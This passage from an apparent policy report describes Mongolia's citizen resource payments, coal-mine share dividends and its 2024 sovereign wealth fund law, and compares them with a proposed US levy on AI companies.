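Inflation particularly hurt the people the payments helped most. Eurasia Review's *Mongolia* reports a World Bank finding that rising food prices had cut the real wages of the poorest Mongolians by 13 percent. A herder with animals to sell might gain from higher meat prices, but a cleaner in the capital needed much of her 21,000 tögrög payment to buy the same food as before.

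For the United States, Mongolia's experience is most relevant to how Congress might fill the gap between the AI fund's cash and the promised amount. Congress could borrow against the profits that AI companies are expected to make in the 2030s, as Mongolia borrowed against its future royalties.

After the 2012 election, a new government again limited the payments to children. Ending the universal payment seems to have been easier than it would be in Alaska. Mongolians had received it for less than three years, and many had never liked the idea. Brookings cites a figure of 87 percent who opposed cash and preferred other benefits.

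### The 1,072 shares

The government also gave citizens shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state-owned company that mines one of the world's largest deposits of coking coal, which steelmakers use. In 2011 the government granted every citizen 536 shares but banned them from selling until the mine had roads, a railway, a power supply and steady exports, according to Mongolia Economy's *Altankhuyag* (2011).

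In April 2012 parliament raised the number of shares per person to 1,072 and valued them at 933 tögrög each, or almost exactly 1 million tögrög a person. This counted towards the 1.5 million that politicians had promised. A week before a parliamentary election, the government offered to buy the shares back for 1 million tögrög in cash from anyone who didn't want to wait for the company to list on the stock market, Tokyo Weekender reports.

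People who kept their shares waited years for any income. Coal prices fell and the company lost money until 2017. Once it had paid off most of its debt, Prime Minister Khurelsukh Ukhnaa ordered ministers and the company's state owner to get a dividend to citizens within the quarter, according to gogo.mn's *Earnings per share of Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi stands at MNT 48*. The latest company dividends have varied widely:

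| Profit year | Dividend per share | For 1,072 shares, before tax | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 266 tögrög | 285,000 tögrög (about $80) | April 2024 |
| 2024 | 266 tögrög | 285,000 tögrög (about $80) | In instalments from 2025 |
| 2025 | 65.55 tögrög | 70,000 tögrög (about $20) | Due by 30 April 2026 |

The last payment was smaller because the company's profit fell from 4.5 trillion tögrög to 1.1 trillion. Citizens' payments fell by three-quarters in one year, even though the company still paid out most of its profit. Oyun-Erdene (2026) reports in *ETT to payout 2025 dividends to shareholders by April 30* that Mongolian shareholders were due 208.5 billion tögrög of the 786.6 billion total dividend. The state received most of the rest.

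Each Mongolian owns the shares personally, so parliament cannot spend the dividend on schools, as Alaska's legislature can with the Permanent Fund's yearly draw. Politicians still have a lot of influence over payments, because the state controls the company and can press it to pay. The April 2024 payment reached citizens about two months before a parliamentary election.

Even in a good year, the state receives far more from the company in taxes than citizens receive in dividends. In 2024 Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi paid 3.5 trillion tögrög in taxes and fees, according to the Mongolian Mining Journal. The dividend of 285,000 tögrög each for about 3 million citizens came to less than 0.9 trillion.

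### The 34 percent rule

In April 2024 Mongolia's parliament passed a law creating a national wealth fund with three parts. One saves for future generations, one pays for development projects and one holds savings for individual citizens. Parliament also changed the mining law that day.

Two mining rules set a 34 percent limit. The first limits the state's share of a strategically important deposit to 50 percent if public money paid for the exploration, and to 34 percent if a private company paid. That rule is older than the wealth fund, but the 2024 changes extended it to related deposits, as PwC's *Tax and Legal Alert* (2024) explains. The second rule is new and prevents any single investor from holding more than 34 percent of a company that mines a strategic deposit.

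The Star reported that the changes also let the government take its shares without compensating the owners. Mongolia's law is therefore the closest existing parallel to the Sanders levy, closer than anything Sweden enacted. Mongolia sensibly takes a smaller share from companies that paid to find the minerals themselves, but the Sanders bill makes no such allowance for companies that spent their own money training AI models.

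Investors objected much as American AI companies might. Creamer Media's *Mongolia defends plan to tap mining riches for new sovereign wealth fund* (2024) reports that the chairman of the Australian Chamber of Commerce said such policies would send foreign investment elsewhere. A spokesperson for MAK, a Mongolian company developing a large copper mine, predicted a significant fall in that investment. Investors can fund mines in other countries even though Mongolia's minerals cannot be moved.

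It is too early to tell whether the objectors were right, partly because the state has been slow to apply the rule to private mines. The government planned to work out its share separately for each deposit. According to an interview in the Mongolian Mining Journal, the main burden falls on a few state-owned companies. The first savings, about 139,000 tögrög a person for 2024, also came from state-linked companies.

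Citizens can see their balance on a government app but cannot spend it yet. In February 2026 the savings existed only as electronic entries, which people are supposed to be able to use from 2030, according to shuud.mn's *2030 онд иргэн бүрт ₮10 сая хуримтлагдана* (2026). According to its headline, every citizen will have 10 million tögrög by then, but seven years of deposits at the 2024 rate would total less than 1 million before any investment returns.

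The Open Society Forum's *Law on the National Sovereign Wealth Fund and Its Implementation* says parliament passed the law hastily, and it cites the Human Development Fund as a warning. By late September 2026, the sovereign wealth fund's managers were already discussing its reform with the IMF, according to the public broadcaster МҮОНРТ's *Үндэсний баялгийн сангийн шинэчлэл, уул уурхайн салбарын төлөвийн талаар санал солилцлоо* (2026).

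Keeping people from withdrawing the savings until 2030 may be the hardest part. In February 2025 the government let citizens choose what to do with their coal dividend. Of the first 256,000 people to answer, 243,000 wanted cash and 12,000 wanted to save it, gogo.mn (2025) reported. Those who answered within a day or two were probably the most eager for the money, so the full population may be more willing to save. But Mongolia's next regular parliamentary election is due in 2028, and a candidate could win votes by offering to open the accounts two years early.
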